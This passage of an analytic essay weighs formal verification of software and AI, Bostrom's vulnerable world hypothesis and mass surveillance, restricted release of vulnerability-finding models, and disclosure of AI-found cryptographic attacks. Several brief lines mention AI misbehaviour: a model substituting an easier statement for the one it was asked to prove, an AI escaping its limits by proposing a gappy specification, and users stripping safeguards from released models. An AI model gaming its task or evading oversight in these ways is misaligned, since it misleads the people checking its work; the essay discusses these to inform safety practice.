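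The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suppose that the model has at most an ε chance of being wrong at each step. An AI that the verifier has proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, this minimum probability is 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand, and 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million. An AI that works all year takes far more than 1,000 steps, so its world model would have to be extremely accurate.

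Each of the three parts can be stronger or weaker. The weakest verifiers are informal tests, and the strongest produce a proof short enough for a person to read. Specifications range from none at all to a complete account of everything people want in every situation, which nobody expects to write soon. Under the proposal, the AI that writes the proofs would train only on mathematics and computer science and could act only by adding to a library of proofs. This AI resembles the tightly limited first system in Omohundro's scaffolding strategy.

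### Molecules, harm and missing rules

Critics had doubted the idea before either paper appeared. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who suspected that any AGI people could prove safe in advance would need too much computation to build. He added that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revised their theories.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules on which to base proofs. Even with such rules, a proof would need very accurate data about the starting conditions. Proving a new molecule harmless, for example, might require data on what is already in a patient's body.

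*Formal Verification is Overrated* compares such a proof about biology to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists still can't explain a large share of human RNA, and the proof would also need quantum chemistry. The speaker favours using AI to write verified software, but does not think this can replace work on making AI safe. He also thinks a plan to build only verified tools would be uncompetitive, because others would still build generally capable AI.

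Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. First, a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee but avoids overstating it. Second, if an AI can reliably plan a takeover, an accurate enough model of the world must be possible. Third, every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model makes them explicit.

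The third reply is the best. The second is weaker because an attacker needs a model good enough for only one plan, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the AI might try. The attacker's model may also be useless to inspectors if nobody can read it.

Even a perfect model would not settle what counts as harm. A patient might ask a chatbot that must never give harmful advice whether to risk surgery, and reasonable people would disagree about the answer. Engineers can measure something easier instead, such as whether the patient lives another year. But an AI that pursues this measure hard enough may score well without doing what people wanted. It might advise against every operation with a short-term risk, including those that would add ten years to the patient's life.

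Narrow specifications are much more practical. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens and computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials. The DNA machines are feasible because engineers can check a sequence against a list without knowing what it would do in a body. But the check gives no protection against a dangerous virus missing from the list, and a terrorist with an AGI might design one.

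Engineers have known these methods for decades but rarely use them outside a few fields. Chip designers often prove small parts of a design correct and test the rest with random inputs. Supporters of the proof programme reply that past practice is a poor guide because both the attackers and the tools for writing proofs are about to become much stronger. The tools have become much stronger since 2023, as supporters predicted.

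### Ethereum's secure core

In *Formal Verification in the Ethereum Protocol*, presented at an Ethereum conference in November 2024, Pearce, Konnov and colleagues discussed why so few developers used formal verification, although Buterin thought bugs in code were probably Ethereum's biggest technical risk. Tegmark and Omohundro had named Ethereum as a system worth verifying in 2023.

Buterin names neither of them in his 2026 essay. He thanks people who work on Ethereum and cryptography, and most of his examples come from those fields. He treats AI-assisted verification as a faster continuation of trends that have already made software safer, such as programming languages that prevent memory errors.

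He recommends proof where the goal is much simpler than the program. One of his examples is the STARK, a kind of cryptographic proof that a computation was done correctly. STARK software is very complicated, but its main security property can be stated in one sentence. If someone presents a valid STARK that a program gives a certain output, either the output is right or someone has broken the hash function, the scrambling method the STARK relies on.

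A proof can also make software faster. Programmers normally write in readable languages and let a compiler produce the machine code. Buterin suggests having an AI write the machine code directly and prove that it always gives the same results as a slow, readable version. People could then check the readable version and run the fast one.

The cryptography engineer Yoichi Hirai is trying this in *evm.asm*, a version of the virtual machine that runs Ethereum's contracts. Its proofs cover the machine code, so a compiler bug can't invalidate them. In zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, the developer describes approving the AI's work on a phone in a café, at 200 to 600 changes a day. But *evm.asm* is an early experiment and isn't yet connected to the software that Ethereum's computers run.

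Other projects have finished smaller parts. Sun's *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits* (2026) reports proofs for two hash functions in a system for producing zero-knowledge proofs. Nethermind's *A Trustworthy Formal Model of EVM Yul in Lean* describes a mathematical model of Ethereum's virtual machine that passed 22,330 of 22,332 official tests. The tests matter because proofs based on the model are only useful if it behaves like the real virtual machine.

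Buterin plans to go much further. In September 2026, he said that Hegota, an Ethereum upgrade planned for 2027, would probably be the last ordinary one before automated formal verification and other new methods became the focus of the roadmap, according to The Block's *It's really not just a blockchain anymore* (2026). In a November interview reported in EconoTimes' *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Says AI Could Speed Upgrade Work* (2026), he said the work might have taken 20 years without AI, by the standards of five years earlier.

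Buterin wants to verify only a small core, such as part of an operating system or Ethereum itself, and surround it with ordinary programs that have no more authority than they need, as Peterson and colleagues recommended. AI will probably produce a lot of careless code for the outer programs, which he accepts because a buggy photo editor can be better than none.

### Verified programs that failed

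Buterin devotes much of the essay to failures of formal verification. In 2011 researchers found bugs in CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof of correctness. The compiler could produce an instruction containing a number too large for the space available, because the proof's model of the processor omitted that size limit.

In November 2025, an engineer found that libcrux, a verified cryptography library, could produce different keys from the same input on different computers. The fault was in a part that nobody had finished verifying. Another part could crash on receiving a malformed message. Users who hear that a library is verified may not know which parts the proofs cover.

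Some failures start with a wrong assumption about the attacker. In 1979 the cryptographer Michael Rabin designed a code and proved that anyone able to read its messages could also split a certain huge number into its prime factors, which nobody knew how to do. Ronald Rivest soon noticed that an attacker who tricked the owner into decrypting a few specially chosen messages could use the answers to find the factors, and then read everything. The proof was correct, but it didn't cover an attacker who could get the owner's help.

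Attackers can also bypass the mathematics. For example, someone nearby may recover the secret key from bug-free software by measuring a chip's power use over many encryptions. Cryptographic proofs also usually rely on the unproved assumption that certain problems are too hard to solve. Ishtiaque (2026), in *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*, reports that Buterin warned in October 2026 that AI may weaken such assumptions. Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin*, reports that by December Buterin no longer considered the cryptography behind Ethereum's validators comfortably safe.

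Listing a proof's assumptions gives reviewers a short set of claims to concentrate on. *evm-smith*, an experiment in which an AI writes an Ethereum contract in machine code along with a safety proof, states what the proof assumes, including that two different contracts never receive the same address.

Buterin's general remedy is to express the same intention in several ways and have the computer check that they agree. A programmer might write a fast version, a readable version, some examples with known answers, and a list of properties suggested by friends. A mistake in one will usually conflict with the others, unless they all share it. Buterin concedes that ten versions of Ethereum's virtual machine could be provably identical and have the same fatal flaw.

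The AI that writes the proof can also change the statement it was asked to prove. Buterin once left a small model to prove a statement, and it substituted an easier one. The checker would accept a proof of the easier statement, so a person still has to read what the AI proved.

### Fermat in 11 days

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two hard steps were writing the code and proving it correct. The best AI system they cited proved 82.6 per cent of the theorems in a standard collection. By 2026, AI was writing proofs on a scale that had seemed out of reach.

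In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The company reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) that dozens of AI agents directed by one researcher wrote it in 11 days. In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human-written proof is about 15,000 pages long. According to *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of agents directed by Axiom's staff finished in 24 days and found errors, most of them minor, in the published arguments.

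These results largely answer the old complaint that formal proofs take too much work. If AI can check 15,000 pages of difficult mathematics in under a month, the length of a proof is no longer a good reason to leave a hospital's login system unverified. The results do much less to answer critics who said nobody can write down what safety means.

Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state: no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians agreed on its meaning for centuries before anyone could prove it. The classification of finite simple groups takes longer to state because it has to define 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptions, and only an expert can tell whether the definitions are right.

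Software is often harder to specify. Suppose a hospital wants proof that only a patient's own doctors can open the patient's record. An AI could now probably write the program and the proof quickly. But if the patient arrived unconscious in an emergency room and the doctor on duty wasn't one of their own doctors, the program would keep that doctor out, as the theorem requires. The specification needed an exception for emergencies and a rule to stop people from inventing them, but a proof assistant would not have detected that either was missing.

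Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two versions differ. This might well have revealed the emergency room case. It works best when the AI has no stake in the result. An AI trying to escape its limits could propose a specification with a gap, so people need to understand what they approve. Hirai (2026), in *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, argues that anyone interested should be able to compare a proof's definitions with what they know, and recommends programming languages simple enough to describe in a few pages.

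### Who writes the rules and who can refuse them

Tegmark and Omohundro want people to write the specifications, with AGI helping to make sure nothing is left out. Society would agree on the safety standards, much as it does for medicines, and the law would require every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to enforce them. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI* would also outlaw building AGI without at least a numerical limit on its risks.

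This is a very strict form of central control. A drug company can argue with a regulator or appeal to a court, but a chip that can't run a forbidden program allows no exceptions. If the specification banned something useful by mistake, nobody could use it until someone changed the rule. Whoever controlled how the rules were changed would therefore have great power. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise part of the danger, warning that no technical safety work would be enough if the first company to build superintelligence captured its government. Dalrymple and colleagues say that people should ideally decide together how much risk is acceptable, but they concentrate on the technical problem and leave most of the politics to others.

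In Buterin's programme, the developers of each system write its specification, and other people can read it, add to it or use something else. The people who run Ethereum's computers choose whether to install an upgrade. After the DAO theft in 2016, a minority rejected the upgrade that reversed the theft and kept the old network going as Ethereum Classic. Buterin adds that people remain free to trust their money to badly written software.

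Refusing is harder in practice than this suggests. Buterin calls the final theorem in one of his own examples barely readable, and most users will have to trust an expert to confirm that it means what they hope, though they can choose the expert.

Verified software on Ethereum or in a hospital protects its users, but attackers can refuse to use it too. It doesn't restrict a terrorist who designs a virus with an AI on his own computers. Tegmark and Omohundro's hardware might stop him if the specification covered his virus and every maker of powerful chips obeyed the law.

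## Who should control the defences

To stop a terrorist who designs a virus on his own computers, someone has to control what he can buy and build, or monitor what he does. Bostrom has made the most careful argument that the world may need such control on a scale no government has attempted. Buterin fears how it would affect both the people who held it and everyone else.

### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks only luck has kept us from drawing a black one.

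Nuclear physics is his example of that luck. A bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If the physicist Leo Szilard had found in 1933 that a battery, some glass and a piece of metal were enough, he would have had to persuade other physicists to stop publishing. Few would have listened without a reason, but giving one would have spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the students would have wondered why, and some would have guessed right. After the first few cities were destroyed, the government might have tried to confiscate all the glass.

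Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

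Bostrom's first premise is that some discovery may let a small group do this much damage. The discovery need not be easy to use. If five moderately skilled people could make a small nuclear bomb in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same five could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years, because one success would be enough.

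The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous, and says he has yet to see a data series that shows it for guns, bombs, germs or hacking. Hacking now looks like an exception, since Sperisen and colleagues found in 2026 that AI had put cyberattacks within reach of people without special skills. His complaint is still fair for germs, but Bostrom does not predict a smooth trend. No one could have foreseen the atomic bomb from the record of ordinary explosives before 1945. Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad law, and this is harder to answer, because a policy designed around an unlikely catastrophe imposes burdens whether or not the catastrophe was ever possible.

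### How good a partial defence has to be

The second premise is that there may be no dispersed defence against the discovery. Bostrom recommends dispersed defences such as air filters and better monitoring of outbreaks, and he proposed the principle of differential technology development. But he says that principle can't solve the problem alone if destruction still has the advantage over protection after both technologies have matured.

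Bostrom also has a mathematical reason to doubt measures that only reduce the number of attackers. Nobody knows in advance how destructive a black ball would be. Suppose 100,000 people are ready to attack, and devastation could take anywhere from one to 100,000 successful attacks, with each tenfold step in that range equally likely. If all of them succeed, devastation is certain. Halving the number of attackers to 50,000 still leaves a 94 per cent chance (log₁₀ 50,000 ÷ 5). Bostrom applies this reasoning to changing people's motives, but it applies equally to a defence that stops a fixed share of attacks. Even a defence that stopped 999 in every 1,000 would leave 100 successful attacks and a 40 per cent chance of devastation.

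A large number of attackers is a problem for much of Buterin's programme, but less so for clean air. If filters and tests are good enough to make outbreaks die out, repeated releases of a pathogen will fail too, however many attackers there are. This depends on the filters being able to stop the pathogen, and Bostrom's point is that nobody can promise that for one made with technology that hasn't been invented yet.

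### The price of perfect policing

If no defence will hold, somebody has to stop attacks while they are being prepared. Bostrom sketches what this could require in a vignette, the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted video and sound for AI to interpret. When the AI detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" looks at the recording and can ask for an explanation or send the police. The names are plainly ironic, but Bostrom seriously estimates that watching the entire world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output.

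Such policing has to be almost perfect. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would carry out mass destruction whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If all of them had the means and the police caught 99.9 per cent, eight would get through. To have a 99 per cent chance of catching all 8,000, the police could miss only about one in 800,000.

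Bostrom does not claim that today's police come close to this standard, and so far no institution has. He argues for surveillance over defence because it is more general. A camera that records someone preparing an attack can help against either a bomb or a virus. That is a real advantage, but the objection that filters and vaccines would let something through also applies to police officers.

Innocent people would also often be locked up by mistake. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

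Domestic policing would not be enough either. Someone could make the pathogen in a single country that refused to watch its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy. Some technologies might also tempt states to attack by giving a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first, and better policing would not prevent that. Bostrom therefore adds global governance strong enough to compel every state. He says one superpower able to impose order in an emergency would be enough for the purposes of the hypothesis. Buterin objected to the same reliance on a single superpower in Aschenbrenner's plan.

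Bostrom doubts that the world could wait for a black ball to appear before building the surveillance system. A blogger might explain how to turn a published laboratory result into a weapon, leaving hours or days to respond, whereas the system would take years to build. So he considers building it early and leaving it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to switch it fully on.

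Bostrom makes no overall judgement on surveillance and world government. He says he has left out most of the arguments against them because those arguments are well known, so his paper gives one reason for control, to be weighed against others. That reason is good if the first two premises hold. But people can act on part of it without accepting the Panopticon, as the case of a laboratory accident shows.

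### A careless laboratory

Unlike Bostrom's team of five, a laboratory that lets a virus escape through a faulty seal does not intend harm, so there is no plot to discover and nobody to deter. Such accidents are the hardest case for decentralised defence, because everyone's safety depends on a laboratory that most people have never heard of.

Something similar happened in 1978, a year after the last natural case of smallpox. Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked in the same building as a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the disease and died. Health workers isolated her contacts and vaccinated hundreds of people, and only her mother also fell ill. Over the next few years, governments had laboratories around the world destroy their stocks of the virus or hand them over, until only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially kept any.

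Local protection contained that outbreak because a vaccine already existed. With a new virus, defenders would have to rely on filters, masks and tests until a vaccine arrived. Restricting the stocks made another accident much less likely. This was strict central control, but it applied only to a few dozen laboratories.

The Panopticon would have added very little, because a technician whose equipment leaks would look to the AI and the officer like any other technician at work. Bostrom's narrower proposals would address the problem far better. They include background checks and monitoring for staff in certain laboratories, closer tracking of key materials, and having a few well-supervised companies make DNA to order instead of letting everybody buy a machine to do it at home. He warns that such measures cover only some of the possible black balls and may work only for a time.

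Letting a few supervised companies control the supply of DNA also conflicts with Buterin's hope that people anywhere will be able to manufacture open-source vaccines, because a small vaccine maker may need the same DNA. If the companies refuse a laboratory in Kenya because checking it costs too much, they remove a danger but also deny the country a defence. Requiring them to serve every customer who passes a published test would reduce this problem, but it would not remove their power, and somebody would still have to write the test.

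I would accept central control of dangerous pathogens, despite its drawbacks. Buterin's local defences are worth having, but none of them makes it safe to let anyone keep a lethal virus. The case for control is strongest when a danger passes through a few places that inspectors can visit. It gets weaker as the number of places grows, and it is weakest when inspectors have only people to inspect.

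### A population register in Amsterdam

The Panopticon's designers would presumably mean well, as did the Dutch officials who kept population registers before the Second World War. The registers recorded each person's address and religion for ordinary administration. Germany took them over when it invaded in 1940. About three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, compared with about a quarter in France, and historians cite the quality of the Dutch records as one of several reasons for the difference. In March 1943 a resistance group set fire to the Amsterdam registry but destroyed only part of the files.

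A paper register listed where people lived, while a freedom tag would also show whom they met, what they said and who was planning to burn the registry. This is why Buterin thinks concentrated power can become permanent. A ruler with the Panopticon could find his opponents before they could organise. Bostrom concedes much of this, writing that such tools could help despots survive rebellions, and that political progress might end for good if a harmful ideology captured a world government.

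A small yearly risk adds up over a long period. If a tyrant has a 1 per cent chance each year of taking control of a surveillance system, the chance over 50 years is about 39 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Nobody knows the true yearly risk, but the system would have to run for as long as the dangerous knowledge existed, which could be for ever.

Bostrom replies that designers could require several independent parties to agree before the system reveals anything, and could limit what it reveals, much like the automatic monitoring that Peterson and colleagues preferred. This would protect well against one corrupt official, but not against an occupying army that arrests all the parties before they can destroy their keys. Even if they destroyed the keys in time, the army could put new software in the cameras. Bostrom also replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun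 in a panic. That could be true, but people can use the same argument to justify almost any power they want to hold.

Buterin instead proposes defences that don't require people to trust whoever runs them. In a 2025 essay on openness, available in translation on ChainCatcher, he argues that even the possibility of a hidden back door makes people ask whether someone they trust built a device, and that this shifts power to whoever decides when the normal rules stop applying. To avoid this, he wants open-source software, hardware and biotechnology that people can verify, ideally for themselves.

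"Ideally" is an important qualification, because hardly anybody can check a chip, and most people who install an air sensor will trust somebody's word that it doesn't record their conversations. Openness gives people a choice of whom to trust, and a chance that one of many experts will speak up if something is wrong. That is much weaker than needing no trust at all, but the Dutch had no choice about whom to trust with their registry.

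In *Balance of power*, posted in December 2025, Buterin extended the argument from devices to institutions. He fears big companies, governments and crowds, and he wants to stop any of them from pulling far ahead. He favours rules that spread know-how, such as the European Union's common charging socket and bans on contracts that prevent employees from joining a rival. But spreading know-how also spreads the ability to do harm, which is Bostrom's first premise. Buterin's answer is to build the defences of d/acc at the same time, so his position depends on those defences working, just as Bostrom's depends on the controllers staying honest.

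The conflict is even sharper with AI, because a model is a file. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* points out that once a developer publishes a model, users can and generally do remove its safeguards. It calls for strong restrictions on what developers may release, like those on the details of nuclear weapons. It also doubts that open models would spread power much, since Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate operating systems despite open alternatives. But one of those alternatives, Linux, runs most of the world's servers, and a company that dislikes Microsoft's terms can use it, so the comparison is less discouraging than it sounds.

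Keep The Future Human suggests centralising control of AI's risks while spreading its abilities and profits. Public or non-profit bodies would develop AI under strict safety rules, and everyone would have an assistant with a legal duty to put its user first. In principle this gives both sides most of what they want, but whoever controls the risks also has to decide who gets the abilities. AI companies began making that decision in 2026 for models that find flaws in software.

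### Project Glasswing and the people outside it

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026, along with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It gave the model to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. According to the announcement, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed it. OpenAI's counterpart, Trusted Access for Cyber, takes applications from security workers who prove their identity.

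The case for giving defenders access first is strong, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model shows. Suppose the defender of a program with ten flaws gets a better tool for finding them and repairs eight, while the attacker, still using the old tool, finds one. The attacker then has an average of 0.2 unrepaired flaws to exploit (1 × 2 ÷ 10), compared with 2.5 when each side finds five.

That benefit goes to software whose maintainers are inside the group. A programmer outside it might look after a small payroll library in her spare time and have found one of its ten flaws. When an attacker eventually gets a comparable model and finds eight, on average 7.2 of them will be new to her. The project has left her no more exposed than if everyone had received the model at once, but she has not benefited from the months of safety it provided.

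The project can temporarily make some people outside it less safe. When a large company releases a repair, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. A hospital that installs updates twice a year is then more exposed than it was when nobody knew about the flaw. More repairs mean more of these periods of exposure, and the hospital has no say in when they begin.

Choosing partners by invitation also gives the developer a kind of power that Buterin distrusts. The launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security, and early access to the best tool is worth a lot to a security company. A government that Anthropic left out has to hope that a supplier on the list will protect it. There was a reasonable argument for starting with big companies, since one repair to a common operating system protects a vast number of people, but that argument gets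 weaker the longer the list stays short.

Nor does restricting access keep a model harmless. The attack on Hugging Face came mostly from a model that OpenAI had kept to itself.

Giving some users early access to a model makes sense if the restriction on everyone else is temporary. Security researchers have long set similar deadlines for individual flaws. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a company 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing the details, whether or not the company is ready. A developer could likewise set a date for opening its model more widely and, until then, admit anyone who can show that they maintain software other people depend on. The payroll programmer would qualify. The developer could open the model to more users without publishing the file, and could still refuse requests that look like attacks.

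### The lattice papers

People can usually fix a flaw in a program. But if the flaw is in the mathematics of encryption, they may have to replace the method in every phone, bank and passport that uses it, which takes years. This makes it much harder to decide what to publish.

Most encryption in use today would fail against a large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built. The main replacements use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point closest to a given spot is easy in two dimensions and, as far as anybody knows, extremely hard in hundreds. Ishtiaque reports that on 8 October Buterin singled out lattices as a worry, because AI might discover weaknesses that human mathematicians had missed. Such weaknesses would threaten ML-DSA, an American standard for digital signatures, and methods for computing on encrypted data.

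On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, presenting results that one of its internal models had found. The Record (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain lattices with extra structure. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, which means it grows far more slowly than exponential time as the problem gets bigger.

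An attack can be a great advance and still break nothing. In an invented example with a problem of size n = 1,000, one method takes 2ⁿ steps, or 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and a faster one takes n to the power log₂ n, or about 2⁹⁹. At a billion billion steps a second, the faster method would still take some 25,000 years. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (2026), concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the real attack does not break the American standards. The panel expected the attack to improve and advised people to carry on switching to the new cryptographic methods. NIST, the agency responsible for the standards, said on 3 December that it remained confident in them.

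This disclosure went well. Cryptographers could read the attack, judge its scope and tell everyone else what to do. The disclosure included good news as well as bad, and because the proofs were machine-checked, nobody had to take the company's word for the theorems.

### The results nobody published

The same week, officials were dealing with unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency distinguished these discoveries from the lattice papers. They led American officials to urge a faster switch to newer encryption, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The public was not told what the discoveries were, and on 3 December Buterin criticised the vague warnings and asked for open publication.

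The officials were in roughly the position Bostrom had imagined for Szilard. Explaining the danger would give the method to anyone able to use it, but without an explanation they would have trouble persuading people to act. The case for withholding is stronger here than for ordinary software flaws, because attackers could use a published method at once, while defenders would need years to replace the old encryption. Intelligence agencies and criminals may also have stored encrypted messages, hoping to read them later, and no upgrade can protect those copies. Even a few months' delay could let banks and hospitals protect their most important systems first.

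How much a delay achieves depends on how soon somebody else finds the same thing. Suppose ten groups have AI good enough to find it, and each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so in any month. The chance that none has found it after six months is under 5 per cent (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). These numbers are guesses, but AI has made secrets of this kind harder to keep, since a rival can rediscover them without spying. A rival that did so would have no duty to announce it.

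Vagueness also does harm. A bank that doesn't know which method is in danger can't tell whether to start with its customers' logins or its archives. Someone who uses the most exposed system may do nothing, while others spend money replacing things that were safe. Secrecy also weakens accountability. Bostrom recalls the American magazine *The Progressive*, which published secrets of the hydrogen bomb in the 1970s. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that when a few experts can put a subject off limits, the people who run nuclear weapons can escape scrutiny. Publishing a bomb design was a reckless way to make the point, but a government that keeps an attack secret can also use it, and citizens can't check that it doesn't.

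There are options between silence and full publication. Officials could name the methods at risk and say roughly how much security each has lost, without describing the attack. If the attack runs on existing computers, its discoverers could prove they have it by breaking a test key that outsiders generated. A zero-knowledge proof might do the same for an attack that is still theoretical. They could also promise to publish on a fixed date. Any of these would have addressed much of Buterin's complaint while giving attackers little or no help.

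### Why Ethereum can't keep a secret

Buterin also had a practical reason to object. A government can brief a bank's engineers in confidence, and the bank can then change its systems without telling its customers why. This can't be done for Ethereum, because its cryptography changes only when several independent teams have written new software and thousands of people have chosen to install it. That is too many people to keep the reason secret. Decentralised defences therefore depend on publication, and officials who handle a danger through private briefings protect only the organisations they can contact directly.

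Ethereum's users can act fast once everybody knows what the problem is. After the DAO theft in 2016, they agreed on a remedy and installed it in about five weeks. Replacing the signatures the network depends on is a much bigger job, and by December Buterin no longer considered those signatures comfortably safe.

His advice to coin owners has been calmer than the officials' warnings might suggest. According to Ishtiaque, he told them in October not to rush to move their money to new wallets. People who hurry can mistype addresses, lose passwords or fall for criminals who offer to help them move, and anyone who moved to a lattice-based wallet that autumn would have been relying on the mathematics he was worried about.

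EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems*, published on 7 December, reports that Buterin thinks AI is unlikely to break existing cryptographic methods completely. Very complicated attacks can take so much extra computation that the theoretical gain disappears in practice. Some systems may still need longer keys, which would make them slower. If a serious shock comes, he expects it to happen once and lead to tougher standards, rather than begin an endless series in which every defence fails.

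That forecast again puts him at the hopeful end of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, where defenders outlast the supply of weaknesses. Cryptographers have better grounds for this hope than biologists, because they can lengthen a key to resist stronger attacks, and nobody can extend the immune system in the same way. But cryptographers need to know how good the attacks have become to choose the right key length, and in the first week of December some of the people who knew were withholding that information.
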